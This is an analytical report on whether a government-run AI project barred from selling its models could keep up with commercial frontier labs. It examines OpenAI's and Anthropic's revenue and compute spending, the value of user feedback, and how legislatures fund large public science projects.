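# Whether a public AI project can do without commercial revenue and user feedback

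## The case that a non-commercial AI project would fall behind

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and are known as frontier labs. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train one, a lab uses computers to process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the parameters until the model predicts that data well. A further round, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves and how well it does particular jobs, such as writing code. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, meaning specialised chips and time in the data centres that hold them. The lab pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but its inference bill grows with every request.

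Frontier labs sell access to their models, charging the public by subscription and businesses mostly by usage. A public project is an AI development effort that one or more governments own or direct. The European Future AI Initiative is close to one. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, and it pools public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's statement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The lab will start with over €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It will be a non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

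A non-profit can still be commercial, since it can charge customers and spend the surplus on research. A project under a commercial bar, however, is forbidden to sell its models or services. There is a fairly simple argument that such a project would fall behind the frontier labs, and that a public project that tried to sell things would not do much better.

### The argument in five premises

1. Frontier labs pay for much of their compute, directly or indirectly, with money from customers.
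2. Users also supply information about what a model gets wrong and what people want from it, and a developer without users cannot easily buy that information.
3. Money and information reinforce each other. A better model attracts more users, who then pay for the next model and help the lab improve it.
4. Public budgets are a weaker substitute for revenue, and use by government staff is a weaker substitute for use by the public.
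5. Governments sell products badly.

These points are supposed to show that a public project will fall behind the frontier labs, whether a law forbids it to sell or it sells but does so poorly.

OpenAI's account of its own business is much the same as the first three premises. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a "flywheel" in which compute leads to stronger models, stronger models to better products and wider adoption, and adoption to the revenue that buys the next round of compute. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, writes that growing adoption brings not only revenue but also feedback from real use and a view of future demand, which the company needs because a lab has to plan data centres years in advance. Friar counts more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses.

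This is decent evidence of how a frontier lab plans, but it only weakly supports the claim that the loop is as strong as OpenAI says, because a company that raises money from investors has an incentive to tell them that its advantages compound. Friar also lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue, so even by OpenAI's own account, customers do not pay for everything.

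The conclusion that a project barred from commercial activity would fall behind does not need all five premises. Two separate arguments support it, and either is enough on its own. The first is that labs buy compute with revenue, and public budgets fail to match that revenue. The second is that developers learn things from users that they cannot learn otherwise, and civil servants are too few, or too alike in what they ask, to replace those users. A critic therefore has to rebut both arguments. Showing that a generous government could match OpenAI's revenue would not answer the second.

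If commercial revenue and user feedback did not reinforce each other, the project might trail commercial developers by a roughly constant distance, which a government could decide to accept. If they reinforce each other strongly, the gap grows every year, and a project that starts later begins further behind. Governments' weakness at selling products is irrelevant here because the project would sell nothing.

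The case also depends on an unstated assumption that the project aims to be at the frontier. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends a lasting capacity to build open-source models over "simply competing with commercial labs". It also calls for at least one fully open-source model with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary systems. The project would not have to match those systems, but a gap that widened every year would eventually defeat this aim.

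### Who does the selling

A government can forbid its AI project to sell anything, let it sell its own products, or have it license its models to companies or hire companies to sell for it. The term "public project" covers all of these arrangements, but how much of the argument applies depends on which one the government chooses.

Security rules can keep a public AI project out of commerce almost as effectively as a law. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single multinational developer whose hardware would stay isolated from the internet, which would keep out ordinary customers. They expect its first outputs to be scientific results, which member states would share at little or no extra cost. If the consortium later judges general-purpose systems safe, member states would deploy them and divide the profits. Before then, the developer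 would go a long time with no customers and no requests from the public to learn from.

A project that sells its own products can get both revenue and user feedback. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues for something like this. Its proposed project would commercialise its models, with dividends for participating companies and countries and income that can go back into research. Against this design, the argument that the project would fall behind rests almost entirely on the fifth premise. The project would have to run its business badly, for example by launching late or building an assistant that people try once and abandon. How much this hurts the project is a matter of degree, because a clumsy seller with a third of a rival's customers still has far more money and feedback than a project with no customers.

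When a company does the selling, the results depend mostly on the terms of the contract rather than the government's commercial skill. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, with private developers outside it free to train smaller models or build on models from upstream developers. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would let members pass commercial rights to a company by supermajority vote. Under either arrangement, the public project can receive fees or a share of profit, but it does not receive information about usage by default. The company that deals with customers holds the usage data (records of what people ask, how the model responds and what they do next), and if it also trains its own models, it has a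 good reason not to share them. A careless licence could therefore give the public project a decent income but very little information about how its models perform.

### Brundage's unanswered question

People who design public projects often don't start by choosing among these. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, set out one of the more detailed plans in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. His "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort. The members would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, then scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits around the world.

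Brundage lists "how commercialization of the developed IP works" among the details that the general idea leaves open. The full plan remains deliberately vague about which technology the project gives away, which the participating companies sell, and which it releases for anyone to build a business on. Brundage calls this a key question, but admits to having run out of energy and leaves it as "an exercise to the reader".

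The plan partly answers this objection. During the early work on security and safety, Brundage wants spin-offs, some of them commercial, so that people see value along the way and keep supporting the project. That motive is political and has little to do with paying for chips or learning from customers. At the end, people around the world get remote access to the most capable model, perhaps with usage limits, which would generate usage data even if nobody paid. Brundage concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy ("It could be!"), but says that it should complement private companies and should not try to make chips if it has no hope of making better ones than they do. Applied to selling, the same rule would favor licensing.

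The gap matters more in this plan than it might elsewhere because the compute comes from companies that bought it partly with product revenue. Brundage imagines them contributing in small alternating steps. One firm gives 1% of its compute, another matches it, the first goes to 3%, and so on until the shared effort leads the field. Once the companies' best work happens inside the collaboration, someone has to decide what they still sell, or the project will drain the income that supplied its chips.

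Brundage also supplies the best reply to the whole argument. The five premises describe handicaps, and a project with handicaps can still lead if its advantages are large enough. Brundage points out that each frontier lab holds much less than half of the relevant compute and seems to know some things about algorithms that the others do not. A project that pooled all the labs' compute and knowledge might move faster than any single lab, even with no customers. This reply applies only to a project that the leading labs join, so it does not help a European newcomer with €1 billion.

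CERN offers little guidance here because particle physics research doesn't need a mass market. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) pass over both CERN and the Manhattan Project as models for a similar reason. They expect people to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly for commerce.

### Two projects with the same chips

A thought experiment helps separate the effect of revenue from the effect of user feedback. Two projects have the same compute, equally good staff and, on the first day, the same model, but Project U has 100 million users and Project N has none.

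If total compute is equal, N starts with an advantage because U has to spend some of its chips on answering requests. If that takes half of them, N can put twice as much compute into training and research. But if U's users pay exactly what it costs to serve them, and the two projects have equal compute left over, the only difference between them is what U learns from its users.

Some invented but not unreasonable numbers illustrate the difference in scale. If U has 100 million users who each send five requests a day, it handles 500 million requests a day. If N employs 1,000 testers who each write 100 requests a day, it handles 100,000. A fault that appears once in a million requests will turn up about 500 times a day at U and once every ten days at N. A fault that appears once in a hundred million requests will turn up about five times a day at U and once every three years or so at N.

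The raw ratio of 5,000 to 1 exaggerates U's lead, though. U has to find the faults in its logs because they aren't labelled, and it learns much less from the five-hundredth example of a fault than from the first few. N can also use AI models to generate millions of test requests. A paid panel of 100,000 people, each working an hour a week at $20 an hour, would cost N about $104 million a year, which is small beside the €30–35 billion over three years that CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates for a European project. Some improvements don't require users at all. OpenAI's Friar reports that one of the company's models went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, without any change to the model itself. The gain came from a benchmark analysis that led to changes in how the surrounding software retained the model's reasoning and managed its context.

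N cannot easily buy the results of work that people do for their own reasons. A paid tester can judge whether an answer looks right, but a user who puts the model's code into a live product finds out weeks later whether it broke. Someone with a real contract to review brings a document that no tester would have thought to write. The second premise is most plausible for long tasks of this kind, and fairly weak for short questions that a panel can grade immediately.

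Now suppose U earns $5 a month from each user after the cost of serving them. That gives U $6 billion a year for more compute, which N's government would have to match. If U's improved model then attracts another 50 million users, the sum rises to $9 billion a year. If a legislature reliably appropriated that money every year, N's only disadvantage would again be in information. On these assumptions, the money gap grows faster than the information gap, but it is also the one a determined government could close.

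### If nobody else may train frontier models

Several proposals would remove the project's competitors. Under MAGIC, training above a set amount of computing power would be illegal everywhere else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a single global project as one condition on which states could relax a halt to frontier development while still restricting all other developers. The allied partnership could have a similar effect without a formal ban if chip makers sold their most advanced chips to it first, or exclusively.

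If the ban holds, the non-commercial project would have no rival to fall behind, so the argument's conclusion would be false almost by definition. The ban might not hold completely, because some countries may refuse to sign it. Companies could also keep improving models below the limit, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time. But falling behind would no longer be the main worry for a project that is far ahead.

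N still goes without the $6 billion and still sees one rare fault where it might have seen thousands. In one respect the commercial bar now costs more, because it rules out an unusually easy source of income. A sole supplier of the best models could charge high prices, and could probably find customers even if it was bad at selling, because they would have nowhere better to go. The fifth premise therefore loses most of its force under a ban.

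Whether the project needs commercial revenue depends on how fast it wants to move. Brundage values a clear lead largely because the leader can take its time over safety, and a slower project can run on a smaller budget. But Forethought wants its project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it stays decisively ahead of anyone outside.

Going slowly does not make up for the missing information, and this weakens the safety case for a closed project. Hausenloy and colleagues note, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, that some capabilities come to light only after millions of people have used a model. They propose designing systems with known limits from the outset, so that there is less to discover, but concede that there is not yet substantial evidence for such designs. Today a lab with few users can still learn from what happens when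 its competitors release models. Under a ban there would be no such releases, and a sole developer without users would have to find its model's unexpected capabilities by itself.

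## How product revenue pays for frontier computing

The first premise was that frontier labs pay for much of their compute, directly or indirectly, with money from customers. At OpenAI in 2025, this support was mostly indirect. Customer revenue covered 38% of the company's spending, and none was left for research after the company paid to serve and acquire customers. Investors funded the research, largely because OpenAI had those customers. At Anthropic, in the first half of 2026, customer revenue covered nearly all of the company's costs, including research.

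A lab can also pay for chips by selling shares, borrowing, or using a supplier's data centres now and paying later. Or it can belong to a company that makes its profits from other businesses, as Google's AI lab does.

### OpenAI's 2025 accounts, worked through

In June 2026 OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to Ed Zitron, a writer who is scathing about the finances of AI companies, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the company took in $13.07 billion and spent about $34 billion:

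- $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", which is largely the cost of running models for customers
- $5.73 billion on sales and marketing
- $19.18 billion on research and development
- $1.57 billion on general administration

After paying the cost of revenue, OpenAI had $5.57 billion left. Sales and marketing cost about $160 million more than that, so the company roughly broke even on selling to and serving customers before it spent anything on research. Research and administration together cost $20.75 billion, accounting for nearly all of the year's $20.92 billion operating loss.

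This somewhat understates what customers contribute, because some of the marketing in 2025 won people who will pay for years. Revenue had also grown three and a half times since 2024. But OpenAI's subscription revenue did not go straight into training runs in 2025.

So what covered the other $20.92 billion? Mostly investors, but the company did not need that much cash. It pays its staff partly in shares, which count as a cost without draining the bank account. The Financial Times put the year's loss at $8 billion without restructuring charges and other non-cash items, as relayed by Asianet Newsable. That figure starts from the net loss and not the operating loss, so one can't simply subtract it from $20.92 billion, but it suggests that the hole in cash terms was much smaller. (The $38.5 billion net loss that made the headlines is a poor guide to spending, because it reflects a large accounting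 charge from OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.)

Suppliers also covered some of the gap. Microsoft billed OpenAI $17.2 billion for the year, and OpenAI still owed it $3.64 billion at the end of December. If that debt was all unpaid bills, Microsoft was in effect giving OpenAI about eleven weeks of credit.

OpenAI's customers and investors also overlap more than the accounts show. Zitron reports that two shareholders, SoftBank and Microsoft, paid OpenAI $867 million and $303 million respectively in 2025. If all of this counted as revenue, it made up about 9% of OpenAI's sales.

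By the third quarter of 2026, customers were covering more of OpenAI's spending, although its loss had grown. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion, and the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including share-based pay, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the quarter, and revenue covered 43% of it.

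### Anthropic's customers start paying for research

In 2025, Anthropic's finances looked much like OpenAI's. It made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its revenue was about $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in a Chinese report, *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董).

By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had outgrown its compute bill. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) shows that the company paid 55 cents for computing capacity per dollar of sales, on revenue of $16.3 billion, down from roughly two dollars a year earlier. These figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned stock-market listing. Operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in those six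 months, and the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Payments from customers therefore covered the research compute and left a surplus of more than $3 billion.

Dividing revenue by operating costs gives the share of those costs that customers covered. For Anthropic in 2026, this calculation uses operating losses of about $0.7 billion for the first half and $0.57 billion for the third quarter.

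| | Revenue ($bn) | Operating costs ($bn) | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 43% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | over 12.6 | under 37% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 97% |

Anthropic's revenue may not stay well above its compute costs. The ratio of the two fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and Anthropic blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

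### Why a lab with spare cash raised $65 billion

Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*), when its customers were already covering most of its costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion. Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. On either estimate, Anthropic reached the frontier using less than $20 billion of its investors' money.

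The rest backs up its promises to suppliers. Tully counts seven compute contracts worth a total of $630 billion, and Anthropic has to pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. A data-centre company that builds for one large tenant wants assurance that the tenant can pay in a bad year, and $122 billion in the bank provides a fair amount of it.

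Zinner finds that several of the companies Anthropic pays for computing are also among its shareholders and lenders. Amazon, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and committed another $25 billion of equity to it in April 2026, according to the research firm InterCapital. When a supplier buys shares in a lab and the lab spends the proceeds on that supplier's chips, the supplier has more or less swapped chips for shares. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, warn that such circular deals may concentrate the market further.

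The amount of ordinary debt is harder to determine. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that most frontier labs carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate, but they give no figures. The claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's large cash reserves unless compute contracts count as debt. Counting them would be reasonable, since a bill that a company cannot cancel is much like a loan.

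### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their figures for the same quarter, $10 billion and $17 billion, are not directly comparable. Both labs sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes $80 to the lab. The lab records $100 in sales and a $20 selling cost if it reports gross revenue, or $80 in sales if it reports net revenue.

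Anthropic reports these sales gross, while OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net, which caused confusion in the autumn of 2026. Reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion because investors had scaled up its figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, then gave it as $50 billion. 董 reports that investors who tried to convert the figures properly concluded that they lacked the information to do so.

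Gross reporting doesn't change the loss, because it adds the same amount to revenue and costs. But it makes Anthropic look somewhat closer to covering its costs with revenue in the table above. Net revenue is the better number for a government working out how much money it would have to replace, because the lab can't spend the cloud company's $20 on chips.

Annualised revenue can also mislead. It is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it far exceeds what customers have paid. At the end of 2025, Anthropic cited annualised revenue of more than $9 billion, about double its revenue for the year. OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the annualised figure it predicted for December.

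### Revenue as evidence

Revenue also attracts investment. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion around the time of its May funding round, when its annualised revenue was about $47 billion. The valuation was about 20 times revenue, and Anthropic raised $65 billion by selling 6% or 7% of the company.

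If that ratio held, another $1 billion of annual sales would add about $20 billion to the valuation, and selling shares worth 7% of that increase would raise $1.4 billion. So in their first year, new sales could bring in more money from investors than from customers. This estimate is crude, because investors are also paying for growth, staff and a guess about where AI is going. Still, it shows why OpenAI could spend $19 billion on research in a year when its customers contributed nothing to that spending.

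Investors mostly care what today's sales imply about future sales. Anthropic's sales for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, come to $68 billion. Even against that figure, a $965 billion valuation is about 14 times annual sales. Investors who buy at that price are betting that sales will keep growing, and their main evidence is recent growth.

This kind of evidence can lose its value within a day. The lower OpenAI figure that came out on 8 October 2026 did not reduce the money OpenAI had, but *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares fell that day by 8% at the cloud company CoreWeave, 6% at Oracle and 3% at Nvidia. The newsletter claims only that the falls followed the figure's release, though Bloomberg, according to 董, attributed part of the fall to worries about OpenAI's growth.

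OpenAI also reported its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion to investors while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it had already completed the first $11 billion of that round, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In March it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the news digest Your AI Reference (2026).

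A public project under a commercial bar would lose both the cash and the evidence, but it needs the evidence less.

 

A treasury can borrow more cheaply than any lab, and suppliers will usually trust a government that signs a long contract, provided the legislature can commit itself for the full term. But legislators could not check the project's claims about quality against what people pay for its models, as a lab's investors can. They would have to rely on benchmark scores and the project's own assessment.

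### Chips that serve customers cannot do research

One valid objection is that serving customers takes up chips, so a project without customers could do more research with the same hardware. The accounts give some idea of how much more.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI's bill from Microsoft roughly shows how its compute spending divides. In 2025 the bill included $10.59 billion (62%) for research and development and $6.05 billion (35%) for cost of revenue. Zitron guesses that the research part was mostly training. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs for the year at $8.4 billion, which is more than the whole cost of revenue in the audited accounts and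 would bring the share spent on serving customers nearer to 45%.

These estimates of customers' compute use are probably low, because a company has some freedom in what it labels research, and counting compute as research makes each sale look more profitable. Even so, the advantage of having no customers is smaller than in the thought experiment about Project N, where serving users took half the chips and having no users doubled the compute left for research. If serving takes a third of the chips, having no customers multiplies research compute by 1.5.

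Anthropic's customers paid $16.3 billion in six months and used less than $3 billion of compute, so they paid more than $5 for every dollar of compute they used. Some of that revenue goes to cloud partners and sales staff. But if Anthropic had turned its customers away, it would have freed up less than $3 billion of compute and lost the money that paid for the other $6 billion of compute.

In 2025, OpenAI's customers paid $1.74 for every dollar it cost to serve them, and OpenAI spent the difference on marketing. In cash terms, it could have closed its products that year and had about as much to spend on research, but it would have had to ask investors for $20 billion without any sales to show them.

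The objection is stronger when chips are scarce. If a lab cannot buy more chips, it cannot use the ones serving customers for research, however much those customers pay. "Demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today," an OpenAI spokesman said in a Fortune report (2025), and Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term compute suggests that the shortage persisted a year later. In practice, labs with enough money can still buy some capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a data centre in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference. A government that could not get more chips would have the strongest reason to do without customers.

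### If revenue never covers the costs

A different objection is that the private labs may not last. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the United States should take over the leading labs if investors give up on them. They give several reasons this could happen. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models are much alike, which pushes prices down. Business customers are learning to use less. Open-source and Chinese developers, a few months behind, give away similar models.

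If they are right, a public project's lack of revenue matters less, because its rivals' spending depends on investors who will eventually stop paying. OpenAI's own projections are consistent with this, since it expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra.

Anthropic's accounts, which came out two months after the essay, are evidence against the general claim. In November 2025 Fortune reported that Anthropic expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026, but it generated cash in the first half of that year. This shows that a frontier lab can cover its research from sales at least for a while, though one good half-year doesn't prove that Anthropic can keep doing so, especially with $441 billion of bills it cannot cancel.

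A crash would not remove every competitor either. Google could keep funding AI from its other profits, and the Chinese developers that Schneier and Sanders mention would remain.

Revenue also helps a lab that never breaks even. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had to cover 57% of its costs with money from sources other than customers. A project barred from earning commercial revenue has to cover all of those costs from other sources, minus whatever it saves on serving and marketing.

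Schneier and Sanders would split the nationalised AI labs in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, which they say already manages a $200 billion research portfolio. The data centres would run like public water or power utilities, which charge for what they supply. The labs would therefore keep their customers, and taxpayers would cover only the shortfall. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of loss, the shortfall for that lab alone would be about $44 billion a year, more than a fifth of the whole research portfolio. Schneier and Sanders would reduce this cost by limiting training to what the public benefit justifies, which means accepting a slower pace than the labs keep today.

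## Annual public budgets compared with growing revenue

The fourth premise of the argument was that public budgets are a weaker substitute for revenue. Their timing is about as much of a problem as their size. A lab that sells more than it expected can order more compute straight away, but a public project that needs more than it planned has to wait for a legislature to vote, and usually needs another vote the next year.

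### How public money reaches a project

In the United States, a public project normally needs two kinds of law: an authorisation, which creates the programme and often caps its funding, and an appropriation, which provides the money, usually for one fiscal year. An agency usually can't promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so it could not sign most of the long contracts that make up the $441 billion Anthropic owes its suppliers.

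Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations bills before each fiscal year begins, but it almost never does. Instead it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally lets agencies keep spending at last year's rate but not start new programmes. If the stopgap expires before the bills pass, the agencies it covers shut down, except for work that the law exempts.

In 2026 Congress had still not finished the twelve annual spending bills by the end of November, and its stopgap was due to expire on 11 December (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A funding lapse would be the third of the year. The White House has reportedly suggested another stopgap until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Many agencies can manage for six months on last year's funding, but a lab whose compute spending grows fourfold a year doubles that spending in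 six months.

The European Union plans further ahead. Its governments agree a seven-year budget framework with a ceiling for each broad area of spending, then settle each year's budget within those ceilings. This makes funding much steadier but slow to adjust. Governments settled the current framework, which runs from 2021 to 2027, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large sums for an AI project before 2028 would mostly have to come from money planned for something else.

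Organisations founded by treaty are often funded by assessed contributions, where a formula sets what each member owes. CERN bases its formula on national income. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, based its members' capital contributions on how much they used the system, which only works if there are users. Assessed contributions are harder to cut than an ordinary budget line because a member that refuses to pay breaks a treaty. They are also harder to raise, because the governments that would have to pay more must first agree.

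### Escaping the yearly vote

The simplest way for Congress to loosen its own control is an advance appropriation, in which one year's law supplies money for later years. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 did this for a large set of energy programmes.

A later Congress can take such money back if the agency has not committed it to a contract or grant. The White House's request for fiscal year 2027 proposed cancelling $15.2 billion of the Energy Department's infrastructure money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The House committee's bill did not cancel that money, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. But in 2025 Congress did cancel uncommitted energy money from the Inflation Reduction Act, some of which the department could have used in 2027. A project with advance funding should therefore sign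 its chip contracts early.

Public agencies can also avoid appropriations altogether. An agency with a revolving fund charges for a service, pays the receipts into the fund and spends them without a new vote. An agency with borrowing authority can take loans or sell bonds up to a limit. A public corporation can do both. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company founded in 1933, has paid for its power system from electricity bills and bonds since 1959, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money to build a power station. Its debt limit is now $30 billion.

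A project barred from commercial activity could use very little of this. The TVA can borrow because it earns revenue from electricity that about ten million people rely on. An AI project with no income could borrow only if the Treasury promised to repay the loan, which would in effect make the loan an appropriation. The project could charge other government agencies through a revolving fund, but their budgets depend on the same yearly votes. The remaining option is an advance appropriation, which Congress can cancel.

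### When a growing lab overtakes a flat budget

Suppose a government gives its project the same budget, B, every year. A lab spends S on compute in the first year and multiplies that by g each year, so after t years it spends S × g^t. The lab overtakes the project when this equals B, which happens after

t = ln(B/S) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), from the research group Epoch AI. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year.

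If the public project received $100 billion a year, far more than any government has offered, B/S would be 2.5 and the formula would give 0.92/1.39, or 0.66 years. Anthropic would overtake the project in about eight months.

The table gives the number of years for other budgets and growth rates, always starting from $40 billion. The budget in the third row is roughly what the United States would spend if it gave AI the share of its economy that the Apollo moon programme took at its peak.

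| Public budget per year | 4× growth | 3× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| $100 billion | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| $130 billion | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| $400 billion | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 12.6 |

The growth rate of the lab's spending affects how long the project stays ahead more than the size of the public budget does. Doubling the budget delays the lab's overtaking it by six months if the lab's spending grows fourfold a year, and by nearly four years if that spending grows 20% a year. If the legislature multiplies the budget by h each year, g/h replaces g in the formula, and a project whose budget grows as fast as the lab's spending keeps its lead.

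Revenue can't keep growing fourfold each year. Two more years at that rate would take Anthropic from $40 billion to $640 billion a year, nearly as much as the $665 billion that analysts expected the four largest cloud companies to invest in 2026, according to the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo in *Three theses on AI value capture*. The columns with slower growth are therefore probably a better guide to the years after 2028. If growth does slow, a government that could afford $100 billion a year might stay ahead for a while.

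There is little sign of a slowdown yet, though. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI may not secure all of that money, but it would be hard to find a public programme of any size that raised its target by 43% in five months.

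The public project doesn't have to match the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers. If that is a third of Anthropic's total, the project can keep up for three and a half months longer at fourfold annual growth, or seven months longer if spending doubles each year.

### What happened to earlier big projects

The formula assumes a flat budget, but a legislature can cut the budget to nothing. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in Texas with a ring 87 kilometres around. President Reagan approved it in 1987, at an estimated cost of a little over $4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel dug.

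The annual budget vote gave opponents of the Superconducting Super Collider a new chance to cancel it every year, and members from other states had little reason to defend a machine in Texas. The collider's price had also nearly tripled, which justified some scrutiny. In June 1993, the House voted to cancel the collider in the same week that it voted to keep the space station by a margin of one. The station already had foreign partners, while the collider had failed to attract much foreign money.

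Foreign partners help a public project, but they don't make its budget safe. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, depends on contributions from the EU and six other members. The United States left an earlier stage of the project in the late 1990s, came back in 2003, and then in 2008 paid almost none of what it had planned. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked to cut the American contribution from $171 million to $78 million, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the House committee refused. The contribution has survived so far, but its supporters still had to defend it twenty years after the members signed the ITER agreement.

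CERN has had the steadiest funding of the three. CFG notes that its members committed to fund it for at least seven years before they could leave. They have kept its budget roughly level for decades. But Germany pushed through a cut in contributions in 1996, while CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider, and CERN later borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank to help finish it.

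CERN could build its collider on a level budget because it had time. The project took fourteen years, from approval in 1994 to the first beam in 2008, and no rival was likely to finish first after the Texas collider was cancelled. A public AI project on a level budget could not keep up with labs that double their spending every six to eight months.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the clearest current test of how Congress pays for AI. The Energy Department leads it, and it aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade by giving researchers AI, supercomputers and better data, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026). It does not compete with the frontier labs, but it has the president's support and its launch drew comparisons to the Manhattan Project, so it could expect generous funding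 if any public AI programme could.

An executive order can start a programme but can't fund it, and Genesis began with no defined budget, as Kovac notes in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for the office that would run Genesis. The money would have come from unspent 2021 infrastructure funds, so Genesis would have benefited from the same kind of diversion that makes advance appropriations unreliable.

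*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work. Anthropic spent slightly less than that on compute in all of 2023 and now spends that much every four to five days. Meanwhile, the Energy Department is running on last year's funding under the stopgap.

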